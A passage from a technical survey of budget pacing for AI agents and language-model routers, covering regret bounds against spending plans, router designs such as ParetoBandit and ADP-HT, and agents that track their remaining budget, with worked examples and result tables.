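| T^(3/4), without constants | $1,000 | about $31,600 |
| Sinha and Vaze, with constants | $4,239 | about $60,800 |
| LEDGER, with constants | about $9,300 | about $108,200 |
| Overspending if every call costs $1 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

At 10,000 calls, the bound for LEDGER is higher than the most the agent could overspend, and the one from Sinha and Vaze is only slightly lower. Both become useful at a million calls, where they allow about 11 and 6 cents of overspending per call, respectively. Actual violations may be far smaller, but an operator with a short job would have to test to find out.

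A soft guarantee can still be used under a firm total if the agent is given a lower allowance. If the violation were at most $100, an allowance of $0.49 per call would keep 10,000 calls within $5,000. With the proven bound of $4,239, the allowance would have to be under eight cents per call, too little to pay for even a $0.20 call on every task.

Soft limits suit averages, such as the cost per call over a quarter or the delay users experience, because a later improvement makes up for an earlier excess. Mannor and colleagues had similar uses in mind and tested their methods on a processor's power consumption. A department with a cash reserve can also tolerate some overspending, as long as the reserve is large enough to cover the budget violation.

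Spending must never exceed a legal cap or a prepaid balance. Underspending in March doesn't undo a breach in February, and a prepaid account may stop working. These limits need a hard stop, and soft pacing is useful only below it. Sublinear violation is the wrong standard for forbidden operations. If each operation counts as one violation, a bound of √T over T calls would still permit an agent to delete 100 protected files in 10,000 calls, so the operator has to block such operations before they run.

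## Spending plans as a way around the impossibility: 2025 and 2026

In the spend-or-save dilemma, the best strategy in hindsight either spends the whole $500 on the first 500 tasks or spreads it evenly over all 1,000. No agent can imitate both, because by task 500 one has spent $500 and the other $250. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 avoid this conflict by comparing the agent only with strategies whose spending over time stays near a known schedule. If the schedule is $0.50 per task, the comparison excludes the strategy that spends everything early. An agent that spends evenly then does as well as the remaining strategy, whatever the later tasks are like, and sublinear regret is possible again.

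The impossibility result still holds, and only what the algorithms are compared against has changed. If the later tasks are impossible, the even spender ends with 125 successes where the early spender would have had 250, and none of the new algorithms recovers the difference. The new comparison seems reasonable for an operator who wants the money to last anyway, but less so for one who would spend it all on the first day if the tasks were good.

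### How far spending strays from a schedule

Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints*, measure closeness to a schedule with the earth mover's distance. It counts how many dollars have to move to turn one spending pattern into the other, and how many rounds each has to travel. For two patterns c and d with the same total,

EMD(c, d) = Σ_t |(c_1 + … + c_t) − (d_1 + … + d_t)|

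To match the even schedule, the early spender has to move $250 by 500 tasks, a distance of 125,000, or T²/8. A strategy that spends $1 on every other task has to move $250 by only one task, a distance of 250. Strategies that leave money unspent can also qualify, because the schedule may be any pattern that never exceeds ρ in a round.

Suppose the benchmark is the best of F candidate strategies within distance E of such a schedule. With K options and bandit feedback, regret is then at most of order

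α·(√(T·K·log F) + √E)

where α is the most reward that one unit of budget can buy. Regret is sublinear if E grows more slowly than T² and the list of candidates isn't too long. At E = T²/8, where the early spender qualifies, the second term grows in proportion to T and the guarantee is lost. The bound also requires α to be finite, which rules out options that earn something for free.

The algorithm is a version of the two-player price game in which the price moves by at most η per round. If a candidate strategy buys something ten tasks ahead of schedule, the price it pays differs from the price at the scheduled time by at most 10η. Over all its purchases, the candidate pays at most η·E more than it would have on schedule. A slow price also lets the learner overspend for longer. Braverman and colleagues balance the two effects with a step size proportional to 1/√E, or 1/√T if T is larger,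 so the price should move more slowly when the candidates spend less evenly.

They also show that a condition of this kind is necessary. If two strategies are a distance E apart, then at some point one has spent at least E/T more than the other. An adversary can present the dilemma at that point and force a regret of at least E/(4T) against the better of the two. For a million tasks and a distance of a billion, the unavoidable regret is 250, while the upper bound allows about 31,600, which left a wide gap for later work.

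### A fresh choice in every window

The same method handles a benchmark that is easier to picture. Divide the T rounds into windows of length w, give each window an equal share of the budget, and let the benchmark pick the best distribution for each window in hindsight. Ignoring logarithms and the number of options, regret is of order

T/√w + √(wT)

The first term is the cost of learning afresh in every window, and the second comes from the benchmark's freedom to spend its share early or late within the window. For a million tasks, with constants of 1:

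| Window length | T/√w | √(wT) | Sum as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | over 100% |

The last row is the original problem, with a single window that covers the whole job.

No algorithm can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors. For short windows, the proof uses two options whose payoffs are coin flips. No learner can average better than half, but within each window one option pays more by chance, by an amount of order √w, and the benchmark always picks that one. For long windows, the dilemma repeats in every window, with one option paying only in the first half and another only in the second. The rewards follow a random walk, so a dollar is worth the same on average whether the learner spends or saves it. The learner can therefore do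 no better than average, while the benchmark picks the better half of each window.

Much of the regret comes from letting the benchmark switch distributions over time. Against a single distribution that stays within its share of the budget over every stretch of w rounds, regret is only of order √(wT). For windows of 100 rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 110,000. The general algorithm would be far too slow for the window benchmark, because it has to track every combination of choices across windows. Braverman and colleagues give a faster version that restarts an ordinary bandit algorithm in each window and carries the price over from the previous one.

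### Following an uneven plan

An even spending schedule works poorly when demand for an agent's work rises and falls, as it may. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints*, let the operator supply a spending plan b_1, …, b_T that adds up to the budget. This requires only a small change to the algorithm, whose price rule now compares each cost with that round's allowance b_t instead of ρ. The total budget remains a hard limit, but the agent may spend more or less than the plan in any round.

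The benchmark has to keep its average cost within b_t in every round. If the agent sees rewards and costs before choosing, the benchmark is the best strategy that meets this limit, and it can change from round to round. Otherwise it is the best fixed distribution that meets the limit, which can be a weak benchmark when the plan is uneven. Suppose every call costs $1, and the plan allows $0.20 on each of the first 500 tasks and $0.80 on each of the next 500. To stay within the limit on the early tasks, a fixed distribution can make calls on at most 20% of all tasks, so it spends at most $200 of the $500 budget.

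In both cases regret is of order √T/ρ_min, ignoring logarithms, where ρ_min is the smallest allowance in the plan. Small allowances make early overspending more harmful. If the plan leaves one cent for each of the last tasks, overspending by $1 early uses up the allowances of 100 of them, each of which might have succeeded. To deter this, the price must be able to reach 1/ρ_min, which is 100 here, and a wider range of prices means more regret.

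When the smallest allowance is below ρ/T^(1/4), Stradi and colleagues use a fallback. For 10,000 tasks at an average of $0.50, the threshold is $0.05, and the fallback cuts every allowance by 10% and caps the price at 20. The money it holds back makes up for overspending that the capped price no longer prevents. Regret is then of order T^(3/4), or about 1,000 without constants and logarithms. If at most √T rounds have such small allowances, the agent can skip those rounds and keep the better bound.

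The constants are large here too. With an even spending plan at $0.50 and a 5% chance of failure, one term of the main bound allows a loss of about 142,000 successes over a million tasks. For 1,000 tasks, the same term exceeds 1,000, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run that short.

Stradi and colleagues also allow the benchmark to exceed the plan, but the regret bound then rises by the sum of the excesses ε_t over all rounds t, divided by ρ_min. This increase can be large for strategies that alternate between spending and not spending. One that spends $1 on every other task exceeds an even plan by $0.50 on half the tasks, which adds 500 to the bound for 1,000 tasks, although its cumulative spending is never more than $0.50 away from the plan.

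### The largest gap in cumulative spending

*Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, from October 2026, replaces both measures with D, the largest difference in total spending at any point:

D = max over t of |(c_1 + … + c_t) − (b_1 + … + b_t)|

Compared with an even plan of $0.50 for 1,000 tasks, three ways of spending $500 score as follows:

| Spending pattern | Sum of excesses over the plan | Earth mover's distance (square root) | Largest gap D |
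|---|---|---|---|
| $1 on every other task | 250 | 250 (16) | 0.5 |
| $1 on 50 tasks, nothing on the next 50, and so on | 250 | 12,500 (112) | 25 |
| $1 on the first 500 tasks, then nothing | 250 | 125,000 (354) | 250 |

The sum of excesses is the same for all three. The square root of the earth mover's distance is different for each, but it grows with the length of the job even if the pattern just repeats, while D doesn't.

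The paper introduces its method with a puzzle. Red and blue balls arrive alternately, T in all, and each has a value between 0 and 1. The learner sees a ball's value, then decides what fraction of the ball to take, up to T/2 balls in total. The goal is to do about as well as taking all the red balls or all the blue ones. At every moment, the numbers of balls taken by these two strategies differ by at most one.

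The usual pricing method penalizes the learner for departing from the even schedule of half a ball per round, even though the strategies it is compared with also depart from that schedule. The new algorithm therefore measures both the learner's regret and its overspending against the same mixture of red and blue. The learner can always do what the mixture would do in a round, which leaves both quantities unchanged. In each round the algorithm picks the fraction that is best against the worst possible mixture and price.

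For the two colors, this works out to a short rule about how far ahead of the even schedule the learner should be after each ball:

- after a blue ball, by the value of that ball;
- after a red ball, by its value plus half of red's lead, where the lead is the total value of earlier red balls minus that of earlier blue ones, and the adjustment can't exceed 0.5 in either direction.

The learner takes whatever fraction gets it closest to that target. Here is a run with six balls:

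| Ball | Value | Target | Fraction taken | Ahead of schedule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Blue | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Red | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Red | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Blue | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The learner would take 3.7 balls but is allowed only 3, so it stops a quarter of the way into the last one. It collects 1.66, compared with 1.3 for all the red balls and 1.8 for all the blue.

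The loss stays this small however long the game lasts. Before the hard stop, regret is never more than 0.25 and the learner is never more than 1.5 balls ahead of schedule, so stopping adds at most another 1.5 to the loss. If the learner had to choose before seeing each value, it would lose about 200 over a million balls when the values are coin flips, and the loss would grow with √T.

With blocks of D red balls followed by D blue ones, the bound from 2025 is of order √(DT), or 10,000 for blocks of 100 in a million balls. The new one is of order D + √T, or 1,100, if the learner doesn't see the values first, and of order D, or 100, if it does. More generally, for F candidate strategies that all stay within D of the plan:

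| What the learner sees before choosing | Regret | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and costs of the current round | order D·√(log F) | the same |
| Nothing about the current round | order (√T + D)·√(log F) | the same |

The list of candidates can be long, since having 1,000 of them multiplies the bound by only about 2.6. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which candidates will keep to the plan, because it can drop one as soon as its spending strays too far from the plan.

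Part of the lower bound applies to any two spending patterns with the same total. If their largest gap is D, there is a sequence of rewards on which every learner earns at least D/4 less than the better of the two. The early spender and the even spender in the original dilemma are $250 apart, so the loss is at least 62.5 successes, the same as in the direct calculation.

The same five researchers wrote this paper and the one from March 2025. They produced the later paper's main algorithms and proofs in conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT and then checked them.

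The bounds assume full feedback, which agents rarely get, and the constant regret also relies on taking fractional actions. An agent that must either call a model or skip the task can choose at random with the right odds, but this adds a loss of order √B, or about 700 for a $500,000 budget, ignoring logarithmic factors. Spending stays within the budget in every case, because the algorithm stops whenever the next round might exceed it.

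### Where a plan could come from

Advertisers often get a spending plan from the platform. Stradi and colleagues mention that Meta and Google predict how traffic will vary and recommend how much to spend at each point. Agent operators would probably have to make their own plans. The simplest is a daily allowance, such as $25 a day for 20 working days. With 50 tasks a day, this matches the window benchmark with w = 50 and T = 1,000, for which the bound on the loss is about 365 tasks, even without constants.

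Records of past work may give a better plan, and Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample*, found that surprisingly little is needed. Their method uses one past request for each period, for example from the same hour last week:

1. Find the single price at which the agent would have spent the budget on the past requests.
2. Work out what it would have spent on each request at that price. These amounts are the plan.
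3. Follow the plan with a price that adjusts to actual spending.

Earlier work needed on the order of T·log T samples for every period. With 1,000 tasks, that is about 6,900 samples per task. Balseiro and colleagues use one sample per period and get a regret of order √(T·log T), plus a term for how much conditions have changed since the samples were taken. Their benchmark is the best strategy that knows every period's distribution in advance, whether or not that strategy follows the spending plan. The regret is sublinear because the samples give information about the future, rather than because the benchmark is weaker.

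Reusing the old price without a spending plan can fail badly. Suppose every task costs $1 and the agent can afford 500 out of 1,000. Last week the first 501 tasks were worth between 1.01 and 1.02 each and the rest between 0.99 and 1. The old price is then at least 1.01, because any lower price would have let the agent buy 501 tasks. If all of this week's tasks are worth between 0.99 and 1, an agent that keeps the old price buys nothing, although it could have earned at least 495. An agent that uses the same sample as a plan aims to spend $1 on each of about 500 early tasks. When it underspends, its price falls and it starts buying.

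The theorem assumes that the agent sees the reward and cost of a request before deciding, but agents have only estimates of both. Past records also go out of date when prices change. Suppose a dollar can buy at most two successes. If a provider cuts the price of a call by $0.20, the extra term for 1,000 tasks can reach 1,200 successes, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything, even though the agent is better off.

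### What a bad plan costs

Balseiro and colleagues separate two kinds of error. If a plan adds up to more than the budget, the loss is at most the excess times the most successes a dollar can earn. If that maximum is two, planning to spend $520 out of $500 could lose up to 40 successes. If an allowance is too low, the loss is the shortfall times the budget price at that moment. In the running example with a cheap and a strong model, where a dollar is worth 0.625 successes, a plan that is ten cents too low on each of 100 tasks loses about six successes.

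A plan that puts money in the wrong half of the job can lose many more successes, and regret against the plan won't show the loss. In the spend-or-save dilemma, a plan might allot $100 to the first 500 tasks and $400 to the rest. An agent that follows it averages 450 successes if the later tasks are easy and 50 if they are impossible. It has no regret against the plan in either case, but if the later tasks are impossible, it averages 200 fewer successes than the best fixed distribution in hindsight.

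The budget price is a better warning sign. If it is 0.3 successes per dollar in the morning and 0.9 in the afternoon, moving one dollar to the afternoon gains about 0.6 successes. An operator who sees a gap like this day after day should probably change the plan.

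## Budget controllers for calls to language models: 2025 and 2026

The running example, in which an operator divides 1,000 tasks between a cheap model and a strong one, is a small version of a real engineering problem. A router is a program that decides which language model handles each request. Unlike agents that track their own spending, it works outside the models. It fits the theory closely because the models are its options and it usually gets only bandit feedback.

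Several routers from 2025 and 2026 use a budget price or something close to it. The proof for that method doesn't apply to most of them, because operators often don't know how many requests will arrive, model prices change, and nobody knows the cost of a call until it ends.

### A threshold that rises as the money runs out

Panda, Magazine and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints*, describe a router called PILOT that needs to know the number of requests in advance. It learns which models suit which requests, first from public data on human preferences and then from user feedback. This learning phase has no budget. Afterwards, the router considers only models whose expected reward per dollar is at least

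threshold = (L/e) · (U·e/L)^z

Here z is the share of the budget already spent, L and U are the lowest and highest rewards per dollar that any model can offer, and e is about 2.718. The router picks the model with the highest expected reward among those that meet the threshold. If L is 1 and U is 100, the threshold starts at 0.37, rises to 6.1 when half the budget is spent, and reaches 100 when all of it is spent.

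The threshold serves as a budget price, but it follows a fixed formula instead of adjusting to how fast the router spends. The formula alone can leave money unspent, so Panda and colleagues divide the requests into groups, give each group an equal share of the budget and carry unused money over to the next group.

PILOT's guarantee comes from a 2008 theorem by Zhou and colleagues about packing a knapsack when items arrive one at a time. The theorem requires L and U to be known and every item to be small compared with the knapsack. It also assumes that each item's value and weight are known, whereas PILOT has only estimates of quality and cost. A large price cut could push a model's reward per dollar above U, which would break the theorem's assumptions.

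### Pacing without a known end

Many services have no last request. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, replaces the total budget with a ceiling on the average cost per request. For each request, the ParetoBandit router picks the model with the highest score:

score = expected quality + exploration bonus − (0.3 + λ) · p

The bonus is larger for models with little recent data. The number p is the model's price on a logarithmic scale, from 0 at $0.10 per million tokens to 1 at $100. The 0.3 is a fixed charge that the operator can change, and λ is the budget price, which starts at 0. After each request, the router updates two numbers:

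average = 0.95 · old average + 0.05 · cost of this request
new λ = λ + 0.05 · (average/ceiling − 1), kept between 0 and 5

This is the usual price update, except that it uses a moving average of costs instead of the latest cost. Under a ceiling of $0.00066, a single $0.015 call would immediately raise an unsmoothed price by 1.1. Smoothing spreads the same rise over later requests, and about half of it occurs in the first 14.

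Taberner-Miller tested the router on three models whose costs per request differ by a factor of about 530. The last two columns of the table show the models' scores under the scoring rule, calculated from their average quality without the exploration bonus.

| Model | Cost per request | p | Average quality | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.000029 | 0 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
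| Mistral Large | $0.00053 | 0.333 | 0.923 | 0.823 | 0.756 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.015 | 0.583 | 0.932 | 0.757 | 0.640 |

On these averages, Mistral is the better choice until λ reaches about 0.09, and Llama is better above that. The router estimates quality separately for each prompt, so it can still send some prompts to a more expensive model.

The test set had 1,824 prompts from nine public benchmarks. All three models had answered every prompt beforehand, and a fourth model had scored the answers. In stable conditions, average spending was 98% to 100% of any ceiling low enough to limit spending.

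In a second test, Gemini's price dropped to $0.10 per million tokens for the middle third of the prompts and then went back up. The router used Gemini more while it was cheap, which raised average quality by 0.071 under the lowest ceiling. Once the old price returned, spending settled between 95% and 104% of the ceiling. The 4% overshoot was the largest in any test, but it is an average over 20 runs with a confidence interval reaching 9%, so some single runs probably exceeded the ceiling by more. A version with the same learning method but no budget price spent 5.5 times the lowest ceiling in the same period.

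A third test lowered Mistral's quality by about 18% without changing its price. ParetoBandit spent between 95% and 100% of its ceilings throughout. A baseline without budget control also detected the drop, but it overshot its cost target by a factor of up to 6.9. Better information about quality can therefore make overspending worse if the router isn't penalized for using expensive models.

A ceiling on the average cost per request doesn't limit the total bill. At $0.00066 per request, 10,000 requests cost $6.60 and 10 million cost $6,600. Taberner-Miller lists this among the method's limitations, along with the use of stored answers instead of live traffic in every test.

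### Four departures from the classical model

ParetoBandit takes its price from bandits with knapsacks, but Taberner-Miller states that four changes void the formal bounds of order √T:

- **An average instead of a total.** The classical proofs fix B and T in advance and compare total rewards over the T rounds. ParetoBandit has no T, so it has neither a final total to compare nor a horizon from which to calculate the step size.
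- **Smoothing.** The proofs limit overspending through the exact link between the price and total overspending. A moving average reacts late, so the link is only approximate.
- **A ban on expensive models.** Whenever λ is above zero, the router excludes every model whose price per token exceeds the highest price on the list divided by 1 + λ. Any positive λ therefore rules out the most expensive model completely, even for a prompt where it would be worth the money. The best mixture may need that model for some requests.
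- **Logarithmic costs.** A Gemini call costs 28 times as much as a Mistral call, but its p is only 1.75 times as high. The budget price then no longer measures what a dollar is worth, and the proofs depend on charges that are proportional to cost.

These changes have practical uses. The logarithm, for example, puts a 530-fold range of costs on a scale comparable to quality scores between 0 and 1. Balseiro and Gur's analysis of pacing in auctions allows for some smoothing but assumes that requests come from one fixed distribution. ParetoBandit is meant for changing conditions and gradually discounts old data, with an effective memory of about 333 requests. The evidence that it stays near the ceiling therefore comes only from tests, and an operator with other models or traffic would have to test it again.

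### When one call can end the job

The price of a call depends on the length of the answer, which is hard to predict. In Taberner-Miller's data, prompt length explained less than 8% of the variation in a model's cost per request. In the bandits-with-knapsacks framework, the algorithm also learns the cost only after making its choice, but the guarantees are useful only if each call costs little compared with the budget. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a single call can use a substantial share of the budget. In its setup, the call that crosses the limit still finishes, and counts if it succeeds, but no later tasks are served.

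In one of their tests, a commercial router with a budget of $0.202 spent $0.50, so its last call must have cost about $0.30 or more. An operator could prevent such overshoot by reserving the highest possible cost before each call, a stricter form of the reservations in Khan's program. But for a model that can write 128,000 tokens at $2 per million, the reservation would be about $0.26, ten times the smallest budget that Qin and colleagues tested.

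One of their examples shows why average cost is a poor guide here. Put in dollars, there is $7.50 left and a choice of two models. The safe model costs $4 and solves 75% of tasks. The risky one solves every task and usually costs $1, but one call in five costs $9 and ends the job. The risky model's average cost is only $2.60, so it looks better on both cost and success, and any fixed price on average cost will favor it. The average number of tasks solved depends on how many are left:

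| Tasks left | Risky model every time | Safe model once, then risky |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 3.70 |
| 6 | 3.69 | 3.70 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 3.70 |

With two tasks left, a safe first call protects little future work. With five, it is worth its higher price because it can't end the job. With seven or more, the $4 is better spent on several cheap risky calls.

### Bounding the length of an answer

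The router that Qin and colleagues propose, ADP-HT, replaces the average cost with a cautious upper estimate:

1. Use earlier answers to set a few length boundaries.
2. For each model, estimate the chance that its answer will run past each boundary, and add a margin for error.
3. Take the shortest boundary for which this chance is within a set tolerance.
4. Multiply that length by the price per output token and add the cost of the prompt, which is already known.

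Suppose the boundaries are 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and the estimated chances of passing them are 60%, 25% and 8%. With a tolerance of 10%, the router plans for 2,000 tokens, or $0.004 at $2 per million. It then picks the model with the highest value of

optimistic chance of success − λ · (cost estimate / allowance for this task)

The allowance starts from an equal share of the remaining money, so the router needs a count of the tasks left. It grows when recent calls have been cheap and shrinks when they have been expensive. The price λ rises after a call that costs more than its share of the allowance. If an attempt fails, the router tries again only if the best score exceeds a threshold, which rises with the number of attempts and with overspending on the task.

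The paper's theorem covers only the cost estimate. Under several conditions, with 2^K length intervals and n earlier model calls, the estimate exceeds the true cost quantile by an amount of order 2^(−K) + √(K/n). More intervals make the estimate finer, but the router must then learn more probabilities from the same data. The theorem doesn't bound how many tasks the router fails to solve, and Qin and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole policy to future work.

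Their experiments may not meet the theorem's conditions, so they also checked the estimates against actual bills. With four intervals, 98.8% of calls in a mathematics test and 87.6% in a science test stayed within the estimate, above the targets of 90% and 76%. With 32 intervals, the share in the science test fell to 71.5%, below the 76% target.

### Where the gains come from

MATH500 consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. Routers in these two tests chose among five models and could try each task up to four times. RouterBench contains stored answers from eleven models, and routers in that test could make one call per query. The competitors in the table are ParetoBandit, adapted to a fixed number of tasks, and two routers from *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2026). That paper proves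 sublinear regret for a basic method and adds budgets as an extension.

| Test | Budget | ADP-HT | Best budget-aware competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 400 problems | $0.025 | 216 solved | 101 solved |
| MATH500, 400 problems | $0.60 | 387 solved | 384 solved |
| GPQA, 358 questions | $0.025 | 85 solved | 30 solved |
| GPQA, 358 questions | $1.00 | 269 solved | 264 solved |
| RouterBench, about 29,200 queries | $1.50 | total score 9,827 | total score 6,982 |
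| RouterBench, about 29,200 queries | $80.04 | total score 20,200 | total score 19,464 |

ADP-HT's advantage is large on tight budgets but nearly disappears as budgets grow. At the largest GPQA and RouterBench budgets, a router that ignored the budget did slightly better.

Much of the gain on MATH500 and GPQA seems to come from giving up on tasks at the right time. With a budget of $0.05, the full router solved about 291 tasks on MATH500 and 130 on GPQA in three runs. Without the rule for retries, it solved 192 and 63, close to the 197 and 58 that the best competitors averaged in the main experiment. RouterBench is a cleaner test of the cost estimate because it allows no retries. When Qin and colleagues replaced the cautious estimate with an average on that benchmark, the score fell from 15,989 to 14,774 with a budget of $5 but hardly changed with $80.

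They also built a simulation simple enough that they could calculate the best possible strategy. ADP-HT solved 92% to 98% as many tasks as that strategy would on average, even though it had to learn the success rates and costs.

The comparison with a commercial product, OpenRouter's AutoRouter, is harder to interpret. On 844 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, ADP-HT solved 682 for $0.81, while AutoRouter in its default mode solved 623 for $22.86. The $0.81 covers only ADP-HT's test phase and leaves out the calls it learned from on 211 other problems, while the $22.86 is the cost of AutoRouter's complete run. AutoRouter also ran without a budget, since Qin and colleagues recorded one full run in each mode and then cut the record off where spending crossed a given limit.

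AutoRouter's cost-saving mode is a stronger competitor. It had solved only 372 problems when its spending reached $0.81, but its complete run solved 732 for $1.62. ADP-HT never solved more than 710, with budgets of up to $22.86. Failed calls, as many as 137 in a run, lowered ADP-HT's results at the larger budgets, and each budget was tested only once. The test supports ADP-HT for budgets too small to cover all the problems, but doesn't show which router is better when there is enough money.

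### A proof that allows for drift

Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, give a regret bound that holds while the quality and cost of models change. Their router, DR-SPARSE, subtracts a budget price from each model's expected reward, as usual, but uses a low estimate of quality and a high estimate of cost. Agrawal and Devanur's optimistic algorithm did the opposite to explore. DR-SPARSE instead learns about uncertain models from audits, which run a random share of prompts through every model. A hard check before each call excludes any model whose reserved cost exceeds the remaining budget.

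The regret is of order

W + T·√(s/(ρW)) + W·V + √T

ignoring logarithmic factors. T is the number of requests, W is how many recent requests the router learns from, ρ is the share it audits and s is the number of prompt features that matter. V adds up how much quality and cost change between requests. If a price rise makes one model's calls dearer by a tenth of the largest possible cost, V goes up by 0.1, which adds 70 to the bound when W is 700. A shorter window reduces this loss but leaves fewer audits to learn from.

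The proof assumes a known horizon, a total budget and a free fallback for every request, and it leaves the cost of the audits out of the budget. The benchmark must keep its expected cost within the same allowance on every request, so it can't save money for a better period. This restriction is how DR-SPARSE avoids the spend-or-save dilemma, much as the spending plans did.

Lee and Wong tested the router only in a simulation, with 4,800 requests, two changes in model quality and audits of 28% of prompts. With all constants set to 1, the second term of the bound alone is about 907, compared with a total reward of 3,522 for a reference policy given the true averages. Under the theorem, the router also holds back part of the budget as a buffer, which for a run this short would be roughly half the computing budget even with perfect predictions. The simulated router, however, used 98% of that budget.

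Learning from recent data made little difference in the simulation. DR-SPARSE earned 97.6% of the reference policy's reward, and so did a version that used all past data. A router that stopped learning after the first 400 requests earned 96.9%.

The four routers make different assumptions:

| Router | Number of requests | Changing prices | What happens at the limit | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
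| PILOT | known | reward per dollar must stay within known bounds | the threshold rules out more and more models | packing items of known value and cost |
| ParetoBandit | unknown | the budget price follows actual bills | no total limit, only an average | nothing |
| ADP-HT | known | token prices must be known before each call | service stops after the call that crosses it | the cost estimate |
| DR-SPARSE | known | total drift must be small | the router refuses calls that might cross it | regret against even spending |

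Guarantees are easier to prove when the limit isn't on money. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) minimizes cost while keeping users satisfied with high probability, and achieves sublinear regret in cost. Its price-like variable tracks shortfalls in satisfaction instead of overspending. *SeqRoute* (2026) trains a router offline on logs of past conversations. The router cost 6% less than one trained to imitate the logs, and the share of conversations that ran out of budget was 7.5 percentage points lower.

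The budget price carried over well. In Taberner-Miller's tests, spending exceeded the ceiling by 4% with it and reached several times the ceiling without it. But of the four routers, only DR-SPARSE has a regret bound for the policy it actually runs under a spending limit. An operator who needs a firm total has to add a separate cap. Taberner-Miller suggests capping ParetoBandit's total spending over a billing period, but the tests don't include this cap.

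## Agents that track their own budgets: 2025 and 2026

A router controls spending from outside the agent and usually lacks information about how close a task is to completion. The agent has more of that information in its context, the text given to the model before each step. Several research groups have therefore added the remaining budget to this context, or trained the agent to use that figure, so that it can adjust its plan. This tends to improve how agents use their budgets, but it doesn't reliably keep them within a limit.

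### A running balance

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a simple method called the Budget Tracker, which requires no extra model training. It first gives the agent brief guidelines on how to use tools when much or little of the budget remains. After every tool result, it adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool, with a reminder to make the best use of them.

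Web research agents in the tests could make up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. That gain is small compared with the variation between runs (about 1.2 points either way), but accuracy rose for all three models on all three question sets.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
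|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

An agent with a budget tracker and a limit of 10 searches was as accurate as an agent with no tracker and a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less. When both had a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker cost 31% more. The tracker seems to help mainly by getting agents to use more of their allowance. Without it, an agent allowed 100 searches stopped after about 14, either because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck.

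BATS, a larger system by the same group, adds a checklist of subtasks and a check on each proposed answer. It also uses the check to decide whether the remaining budget justifies following a lead further. BATS reached 24.6% on BrowseComp, partly by using leftover calls for new attempts. A version that stopped at the first verified answer reached 18.7%.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a similar feature, still in beta, that shows Claude models a countdown of the tokens left for a whole task. The countdown is advisory, not a hard limit, and includes reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output.

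### Estimating what it takes to finish

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overspend when they know their balance. The agents received 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools at random prices between 5 and 50 units per call. GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget on 32.8% of tasks even though it saw the prices and its spending so far. GPT-5 nano did so on 12.4%.

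Their own method, INTENT, checks each call before the agent makes it:

1. A separate model, trained on logs of earlier tool use, simulates the rest of the task as if every call worked. This shows what the agent currently plans to do.
2. INTENT divides the price c of each planned call by the estimated chance ρ that the call gives the agent what it wants. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs 1/ρ attempts on average.
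3. It allows the next call if the agent can afford it and γ·Σ c/ρ is within the remaining budget. The operator chooses γ, and a higher value makes the check more cautious.
4. Otherwise it blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan, so that the agent can revise it.

Suppose 50 units remain and the plan has two calls, one at 10 units with a 50% chance of success and one at 12 units with an 80% chance. The estimated cost is 10/0.5 + 12/0.8 = 35, so INTENT allows the plan when γ is 1. But if the attempts are independent, there is about a 16% chance that repeated failures will use up the 50 units before both calls succeed. The agent still stays within the hard limit, because INTENT also blocks any call that costs more than the remaining budget.

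INTENT solved 63.8% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and 76.0% with GPT-5 nano, without exceeding the 50-unit budget. Agents that only saw their balance solved 30.9% and 48.5%. Part of the gain comes from blocking overspending, since a simple search method that abandoned any path over budget solved 44.9% and 57.2%. INTENT also used 1.7 and 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent without price information, and the budget doesn't include tokens.

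*Spend Less, Reason Better* doesn't calculate the cost of finishing at each step. Its method has the agent make a rough plan at the start, then keep several unfinished lines of inquiry open. The same model scores how close each line is to an answer. Because models tend to overrate their own work, it scores the progress made in the latest step and adds that to the earlier score. The chance of continuing line i, with score V_i, is

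P(i) = V_i^(1/r) / Σ V_j^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains, in tool calls or tokens, whichever is lower. With two lines that score 8 and 4, the agent picks the better one 67% of the time at the start, 80% with half the budget left and 99.9% with a tenth left. If the budget is nearly gone and the agent has no answer, the program makes it answer from the best line.

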